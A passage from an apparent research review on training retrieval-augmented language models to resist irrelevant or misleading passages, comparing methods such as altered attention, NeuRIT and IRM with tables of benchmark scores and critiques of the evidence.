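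Liu and colleagues conclude that small retrieval models will always let some noise through. They prove this for a one-layer network, but the extension to many layers depends on a conjecture. They also accept that a model like Llama-3-8B should be large enough to recognise noise, so their conclusion doesn't apply to the model that writes the answer.

The second part is about acting on that recognition. An ideal head would give noise tokens no weight and keep the relative weights of the relevant ones. Fine-tuning changes a head's score from $x_i^\top W x_j$ to $x_i^\top W x_j+x_i^\top\Delta W x_j$, where $W$ combines $W_q$ and $W_k$. The added term should therefore be strongly negative for noise and almost equal for all relevant tokens. If $\xi_r$ is the gap between its largest and smallest values among relevant tokens, and $\epsilon$ is the relative error allowed in the attention weights,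 then Liu and colleagues derive

$$\xi_r \lesssim \ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

For an error of 5 percent, the gap can be only about 0.05, because softmax uses exponentials. If training adds 2 to one relevant token's score and 3 to another's, their relative weight changes by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

The inequality describes what a perfect filter needs, but showing that ordinary training can't find one requires further premises. One is that the original attention to relevant tokens is worth preserving. Liu and colleagues argue that a head that learned a new pattern would have to filter and reason at once, and would do both worse. Another is that separate heads can't divide the work. They accept that it would be ideal for one head to filter while another reads, but doubt that fine-tuning can change existing heads enough without damaging other abilities.

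The argument also assumes that the hidden states don't already contain a clean signal of relevance. If they did, a simple $\Delta W$ could lower the scores of noise tokens and leave the others alone. Zeng and colleagues' very simple gate works well, which suggests that some usable signal exists.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to pass the added term through a function:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\max(\xi\tanh x,\;x) & x\ge 0\\ \min(\xi\tanh x,\;x) & x<0\end{cases}$$

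With $\xi=5$, additions of 2 and 3 become 4.82 and 4.98, so the two relevant tokens keep nearly the same relative weight. Additions of 0.5 and −0.5 become 2.31 and −2.31, which pushes relevant and irrelevant tokens further apart. The function has no effect on additions above about 5, so the model can still learn to favour one relevant token strongly. Training starts with $\xi=0$, which is ordinary fine-tuning, and raises $\xi$ gradually to avoid disrupting the model at the start.

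The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average score over five datasets. In the first column, the input contained the golden passages and three distractors. Low-rank fine-tuning trains only added weights, as RetRobust does.

| Training | Golden passages and distractors | Top five search results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 24.7 |
| Low-rank, ordinary | 72.4 | 40.7 |
| Low-rank, altered attention | 74.7 | 42.9 |
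| Full, ordinary | 74.6 | – |
| Full, altered attention | 76.4 | – |

The altered attention helped in every comparison, and also with Qwen and Mistral models. But in the first column, ordinary low-rank fine-tuning alone raised the score by 20 points, and altering the attention added about two more. Full fine-tuning with ordinary attention did as well as low-rank fine-tuning with altered attention. If attention does limit what fine-tuning can filter, the limit had little effect on scores in these tests.

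Liu and colleagues also found that the altered models paid more attention to answer tokens, relative to other tokens, than models with ordinary fine-tuning did. They think this explains the higher scores, but it is only a correlation, since they didn't change a trained model's attention to see whether its answers changed. Because the function treats each token separately, it can filter the retrieved text. Finding the answer among several passages requires more than adjusting how much the model relies on all of that text. None of the tests used counterfactual passages, so they show at most that the function filters for relevance.

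Placing the question before the passages is a simpler change that also helped. It raised the untrained Llama model's score on Natural Questions from 46.7 to 52.4 and GPT-4o's from 56.3 to 61.2. A language model processes text from left to right, so its representation of a passage can't depend on a question that comes after it.

### Looking for robustness in single neurons

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, tried to find the neurons involved in handling good and bad passages, then train only the parts of the model around them. Their method, NeuRIT, starts with 389 HotpotQA questions. Each comes with a proposed answer and either a top search result or a passage that shares nothing with the question. The model has to decide whether the answer follows from the passage. Each neuron then gets a score:

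$$\mathcal{A}=(v_1-v_0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(y)}{\partial v_\alpha}\,d\alpha,\qquad v_\alpha=v_0+\alpha(v_1-v_0)$$

Here $v_0$ is the neuron's activity when the input is only the question, and $v_1$ is its activity when the input also includes the passage. The integral estimates how the probability of the output $y$ changes as the activity moves from $v_0$ to $v_1$. A high score means the neuron's response to the passage made the output more likely.

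This gave Lee and colleagues 7,380 candidate neurons for relevant passages and 7,036 for irrelevant ones. The lists shared 6,240 neurons, so most of the neurons that responded to irrelevant passages also responded to relevant ones. Lee and colleagues kept 100 neurons specific to relevant passages, 100 specific to irrelevant ones and 30 shared. *Parenting* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores whole blocks of weights in a similar way, and also sets aside a group that matters both for following passages and for resisting noise.

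The 100 "irrelevant" neurons may detect only obvious irrelevance, because the irrelevant passages were extremely easy to spot. For example, a question about two magazines was paired with an article on autism. Some of the neurons may also be linked to the verdict rather than to relevance, since the right verdict should always be "yes" for relevant passages and "no" for irrelevant ones.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model is given five irrelevant passages and learns to end its output immediately. Only the 100 "irrelevant" neurons change. In the second, it learns from examples written by GPT-4.1-mini to write a short summary of whatever is relevant in a mixed set of passages. This stage changes all 230 neurons, along with everything else in the three layers that contain the most "irrelevant" and shared neurons.

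The table compares NeuRIT with earlier methods. PA-RAG here refers to Wu and colleagues' preference training. The last two columns split Natural Questions by whether the retrieved passages contained the answer.

| Method | Average accuracy, seven datasets | Answer in passages | Answer not in passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.1 | 79.2 | 20.4 |
| RetRobust | 56.1 | – | – |
| InstructRAG | 60.1 | 76.9 | 19.5 |
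| PA-RAG | 64.2 | 86.4 | 20.3 |
| NeuRIT | 66.3 | 86.7 | 25.8 |

NeuRIT did better than the untrained model both when the passages contained the answer and when they didn't, and the same was true on HotpotQA and SciQ. If training had only made the model rely more on memory, its score should have fallen when the answer was in the passages, so NeuRIT seems to teach some selection by relevance. The comparison with RetRobust is less fair because RetRobust's result came from the published Llama-2-13B version, while the other results used Llama-3-8B. But when Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B with NeuRIT, it still averaged 65.7.

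The ablations give little evidence that robustness depends on particular neurons. NeuRIT averaged 68.5 over five datasets, and leaving out the neuron updates in the second stage lowered this only to 68.2. Without the layer updates, the average fell to 61.8, below the untrained model's 62.1. Stopping after the first stage also left the model slightly worse than the untrained model, perhaps because it had learned to suppress useful passages too.

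Choosing the three layers from randomly picked neurons gave 63.7, so the choice of layers matters. But in Llama-3-8B the search selected layers 29 to 31, the last three. A developer could have chosen those without searching for neurons, and the ablations don't include that simpler method.

Much of the gain also depended on which model wrote the summaries. When Qwen2.5-72B replaced GPT-4.1-mini, NeuRIT's lead over the untrained model fell from 4.8 points to 1.4. The ablations are causal evidence about which parts are worth training, but they don't show what those parts do after training. To find out, Lee and colleagues would have to switch off the chosen neurons in the trained model and see whether bad passages misled it again.

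## Does the benefit last with stronger models and unfamiliar noise?

RetRobust, RAFT and RAAT were all built on Llama-2 models, and developers now use much better ones. If a newer model already handles most bad passages, elaborate training may add little. Ding and colleagues, who introduced the variance penalty (IRM) for this task, tested this by training older and newer models in the same ways. They concluded that the choice of training method matters less as models improve, but their scores only partly support that conclusion.

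### Elaborate recipes against simple ones

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B separately on HotpotQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA. The simple strategies gave each training question one passage, which was a golden passage, the top search result, a random pick from the question's top 20 results, or an irrelevant passage retrieved for another question. The elaborate strategies were RetRobust, RAAT (which trains on the version of each question the model handles worst) and IRM (which penalises uneven losses). At test time, every model received the top five passages from an ordinary search of Wikipedia. The table gives the average EM over the four datasets.

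| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 34.78 |
| Golden passage, questions without one dropped | 35.62 | 41.36 |
| Golden passage, or top result if there is none | 39.34 | 46.01 |
| Top result | 41.66 | 49.15 |
| Random search result | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Irrelevant passage | 39.82 | 45.87 |
| RetRobust | 40.74 | 47.82 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 |

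On Llama-3, training on the plain top result beat all three elaborate methods. Only IRM had beaten it on average with Llama-2, by 5.1 points, and with Llama-3 IRM fell 2.3 points behind. RetRobust and RAAT were already slightly behind on average with Llama-2.

Oddly, IRM scored only 0.14 points higher on Llama-3 than on Llama-2, while every other kind of training scored between 3.7 and 7.5 points higher. On WebQuestions, IRM scored 53.96 with both models, or 150 of the 278 questions. Ding and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that once a model is robust, IRM's extra constraint interferes with learning from clean, relevant passages.

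Noise in the training data still helped the newer model. The top search result often lacks the answer, so training on it includes some bad passages by default. This training beat the third row of the table, which has the same questions but uses golden passages where possible, by 2.3 points on Llama-2 and 3.1 on Llama-3. In another experiment with three training passages per question, replacing all three golden passages with random search results raised the average by 1.8 points on Llama-2 and 1.5 on Llama-3. Imperfect passages therefore helped both models by similar amounts, even though the elaborate ways of supplying them stopped helping on the newer one.

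### Recomputing the gap

The claim of diminishing returns rests mainly on the gap between the best and worst strategies:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{best}-\text{worst}}{\text{worst}}$$

The paper's gaps for Llama-3 can be reproduced from its scores if the first two rows of the table above are left out, but most of its gaps for Llama-2 can't. On HotpotQA, for example, Llama-2's best score was 34.38 and its worst was 30.67, a gap of 12.1 percent (3.71/30.67), but the paper reports 16.19. The table applies the same rule to both models.

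| Dataset | Llama-2-7B, as printed | Llama-2-7B, recomputed | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.19% | 12.10% | 14.04% |
| Natural Questions | 21.87% | 17.56% | 7.90% |
| WebQuestions | 48.53% | 48.53% | 16.94% |
| TriviaQA | 13.55% | 14.65% | 11.74% |
| Average score | 15.95% | 18.76% | 10.92% |

The gap in the average score shrinks by more than the paper reports, but on HotpotQA the gap grows from 3.7 to 4.5 points. HotpotQA has 7,405 test questions, so that increase is less likely to be due to chance than a change on the much smaller WebQuestions set.

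The gap also measures different things in the two models. On Llama-2, an elaborate method came first on all four datasets. On Llama-3, RAAT or IRM came last on three of the four. Much of the Llama-3 gap therefore comes from sophisticated training making results worse, although Ding and colleagues describe the gap as the benefit of that training.

They also compared Qwen1.5-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, this time without RAAT. By the same rule, the gap in the average score fell from 6.1 to 4.0 percent. But on Qwen1.5, the older model, IRM had the lowest average of the strategies compared, at 37.73, while the highest was 39.33. So the only evidence that weaker models benefit from these special losses comes from Llama-2.

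### Do larger models need less help?

Ding and colleagues also trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They compared only golden passages, top results, random search results and RetRobust, so these runs don't show how RAAT or IRM performs at large sizes. The table gives the difference in EM points between the best and worst of the four.

| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
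|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Among the Qwen models, the differences fall steeply up to 3 billion parameters and then stop falling. The smallest model did best with golden passages, perhaps because it needed practice finding an answer in the text. Larger models usually did better with random search results, though Llama-3-70B had higher EM with golden passages on both datasets. Many of these differences are around one point and could be due to chance.

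Other studies give some support to the idea that stronger models gain less. NeuRIT, developed by Lee and colleagues, raised the average accuracy of Llama-2-13B by 5.7 points and Llama-3-8B by 6.2, but Qwen2.5-14B by only 2.6 and Qwen3-8B by 2.8. Mistral-7B, an older model, gained just 1.5, so age doesn't fully explain the differences. In another study, which measured distraction in reasoning models, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward finding useful text. With hard distractors, Qwen3-4B gained 8.8 points and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained 2.8.

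### Why a stronger model might need less training

Ding and colleagues' first explanation is that newer models have lower confidence in their wrong answers. They measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to each token of its answer. Before training, Llama-2's average confidence on HotpotQA was 95.8 percent for wrong answers and 93.8 percent for correct ones. Llama-3's was 91.3 percent for wrong answers and 97.5 percent for correct ones. A model with lower confidence in its wrong answers might also be better at discounting a bad passage.

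The comparison is shaky because untrained Llama-2 matched the reference answer on only 3.3 percent of the questions, and many of its "wrong" answers were probably right answers in the wrong form. A wider separation between right and wrong answers also evidently doesn't guarantee better answers. After IRM training, Llama-3 separated the two by 15.2 points, more than after training on golden passages (11.0) or random ones (12.8), but it scored lower on HotpotQA than either of those versions.

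The second explanation is that strong models generalise well after simple training. Ding and colleagues trained on HotpotQA alone and tested on the other three datasets. With Llama-3, the average was 42.3 for IRM, 42.2 for top results and 41.6 for random search results. With Llama-2, the averages were 40.6, 40.7 and 40.7, so IRM's lead on that model disappeared when the questions came from other datasets. Simple training transferred about as well as elaborate training on both models, so this can't explain a difference between them. The result suggests that IRM's advantage on Llama-2 had more to do with fitting each dataset than with handling bad passages.

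The choice of training dataset affected scores far more than the choice of training recipe. After training on the top retrieved passages, Llama-3 scored 44.4 on Natural Questions if the training questions came from that dataset and 34.3 if they came from HotpotQA. Some of that difference must come from practice at giving the short answers each dataset expects.

The third explanation concerns attention. For one example question, Ding and colleagues plotted how much attention each layer gave each passage. In layers 9 to 16, models trained with IRM, random results or top results all focused on the passage with the answer, but the untrained model didn't. This is a single case, and nobody changed the attention to see whether the answer changed.

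The study tested models only on ordinary search results. Each list of five mixes good and bad passages, and few are likely to be deliberate falsehoods. A developer with a similar system can reasonably skip RAAT and train on whatever the search returns. But the study doesn't show that training on bad passages has become unnecessary. It also doesn't show how a strong model handles an altered cast list, because the test included no counterfactual passages.

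### Eighty percent robust, or half the answers lost

Two studies of models without any special training seem to disagree about how serious the problem still is. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 passages from Wikipedia in different orders. One of their measures is the no-degradation rate:

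$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o}\mathbf{1}\big[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\big]$$

Here $f(q,k,o)$ is 1 if the model answers question $q$ correctly with $k$ passages in order $o$ and 0 if it doesn't, $f(q,0)$ is the same score for the closed-book answer, and $Z$ is the number of combinations. This measure is close to the definition of robustness used so far, applied question by question. Two further measures track whether adding or reordering passages does harm. Every model scored above 80 percent on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90.

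By contrast, *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested five models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters and found that adding passages made the smaller ones miss many questions they had answered correctly closed-book. Given search results, Qwen2.5-7B missed 51.2 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Given a passage that contained the answer, it still missed 41.6 percent. Across four models, the losses ranged from 42 to 100 percent, though the 100 percent figure comes from a tiny model that had answered only 11 questions correctly.

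Much of the disagreement is about which denominator to use. Qwen2.5-7B could answer only 18.5 percent of Pandey's questions closed-book. Losing 51.2 percent of those affects $0.185\times0.512$, or 9.5 percent, of all the questions, so its no-degradation rate would be about 90 percent. That looks excellent, but it includes every question the model already got wrong closed-book, since those answers could not degrade.

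This also explains why larger models sometimes looked less robust. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on robustness than the 70B model, mainly because the larger model had more correct answers to lose. Mistral Large lost its closed-book answer on about 14 percent of the samples, and it was less accurate with passages than without them. If it had kept every correct closed-book answer, its score would have been 12 points higher. Models that know more facts therefore still have room to improve.

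However, Pandey's figures probably overstate the harm. He scored answers by strict exact match, and passages may encourage longer answers that this metric counts as wrong. Four of the five models also ran in a compressed 4-bit form. But answer format can't explain all of the harm. When Qwen2.5-7B failed even though the passages contained the answer, 24 percent of its failures were refusals, and only 7 to 8 percent of failures across the models were due to format.

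Prompting offered limited help in both studies. When Qwen2.5-3B was told to use the passages only if they helped, its score rose from 12.0 to 12.5, still below its closed-book score of 19.5. Cao and colleagues had more success with a prompt that included the model's own closed-book answer as a draft. This made the models more robust but limited the best accuracy they could reach with passages, perhaps because the draft made them rely less on good passages too.

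### Does the training carry over to new subjects?

Training on hard distractors transfers fairly well to new questions. Amiraz and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and tested on three other datasets. When none of the five passages was relevant, the hard-distractor version of Llama-3.1-8B beat the better of the two conventionally trained versions by 3.6 points on PopQA, 6.4 on WebQuestions and 10.5 on TriviaQA. When a relevant passage was present, it scored 3.9 points lower on PopQA and less than one point lower on the others. But they made the test distractors with the same methods as the training ones, so only the questions were new.

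NeuRIT also transfers well. Lee and colleagues trained it only on HotpotQA, where it improved Llama-3-8B by 6.8 points, and the average gain on six other datasets was 6.1 points. They then switched to a different search system without retraining the model. Over five datasets, its lead over the untrained model was 7.0 points, compared with 6.6 under the original system. Two search systems make different mistakes, so the switch changes the noise a little, but both still return genuine text.

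The published RetRobust model did much worse in the same study. It averaged 56.1 over seven datasets, while Llama-2-13B without that training averaged 59.9. It lost 7.6 points on Natural Questions, its own training dataset, so failure to transfer can't be the only explanation. Its short answers may have counted against it if the scoring favoured longer ones. Yoran and colleagues' own test on new datasets had also given mixed results.

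Off-topic passages can do more harm to a model trained on a company's documents than to its base model. *Wnuan* (2026), a paper on a question-answering model for a business, compares a base model with two versions that had further training. For 274 questions, none of the top five passages came from the right area of the business. Adding those passages lowered the base model's score by 4.4 points and the trained versions' scores by 20.1 and 21.2. When at least one passage came from the right area, the base model gained 35.8 points, while the first trained version gained 6.5 and the second lost 2.5. The paper notes that a passage from the right area may still lack the answer and that the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Still, the results show that further training on a subject doesn't by itself make a model resistant to off-topic passages.

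### Does it carry over to new kinds of noise?

There is far less evidence on unfamiliar kinds of noise. On Natural Questions, ATM's adversarial training still helped when a different company's model wrote the fabricated test documents, but it helped less. Even in that test, the task was the same as in training, which was to ignore fabricated text among real search results.

The least encouraging result comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested reasoning models on eleven benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on noisy examples lowered the average score in eight of nine combinations of model and noise, even though the models had seen every type of noise in training. The researchers believe the models lost earlier abilities. If so, the damage from narrow fine-tuning may be a bigger problem for capable models than recognising new noise.

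Models that run their own searches may benefit more from training that includes noise. Lee and colleagues found that a reasoning model with tools such as a retriever and a calculator outperformed the plain model when there was no noise, but did worse than it when there was. *RAGShaper* (2026) describes training a model that runs its own searches on examples that include distractors and recovery from bad search results. Removing both from the training cut the model's average EM from 48.8 to 33.8. This effect is much larger than any in Ding and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3, but the ablation doesn't show how much of it came from the distractors and how much from the practice at recovering.

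False sources differ even more from the noise used in training. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) checked whether commonly used models filter out untrustworthy text in their input. None did so consistently, although models that reason before answering tended to score higher. A good way to test transfer would be to train a model on random passages and low-ranked results, then give it false passages written by people. Ding and colleagues could have run this test on the models they had already trained, which would have shown whether simple training is enough when a source is wrong rather than merely unhelpful.

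### What developers disclose

Some developers of specialised models do describe training on bad passages. *ChipLingo* (2026), a paper on a model for chip-design software, reports that after the model had learned the subject, it relied more on memory and ignored retrieved documents. To correct this, the training data pairs the same question and answer with relevant documents in some examples and irrelevant ones in others. This is essentially RetRobust's approach.

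There seems to be no public account of whether developers train the leading general models on deliberately irrelevant or false passages. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes the training data only broadly, as diverse datasets that include public information from the internet. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, prepared under the EU's AI Act, lists types and amounts of data, such as more than a million hours of audio. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) concentrates on malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed.

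In these documents, "robustness" often refers to something other than handling noisy passages. The robustness section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions for the model. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a false cast list contains no instructions, so a model that resists every prompt injection could still name the wrong actor as Jason.

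The lack of disclosure makes Ding and colleagues' result harder to interpret. Llama-3 may have needed less help than Llama-2 because it is better at reading in general, or because its makers had already trained it on questions with irrelevant passages. In the second case, that training is still useful but happens before others fine-tune the model.
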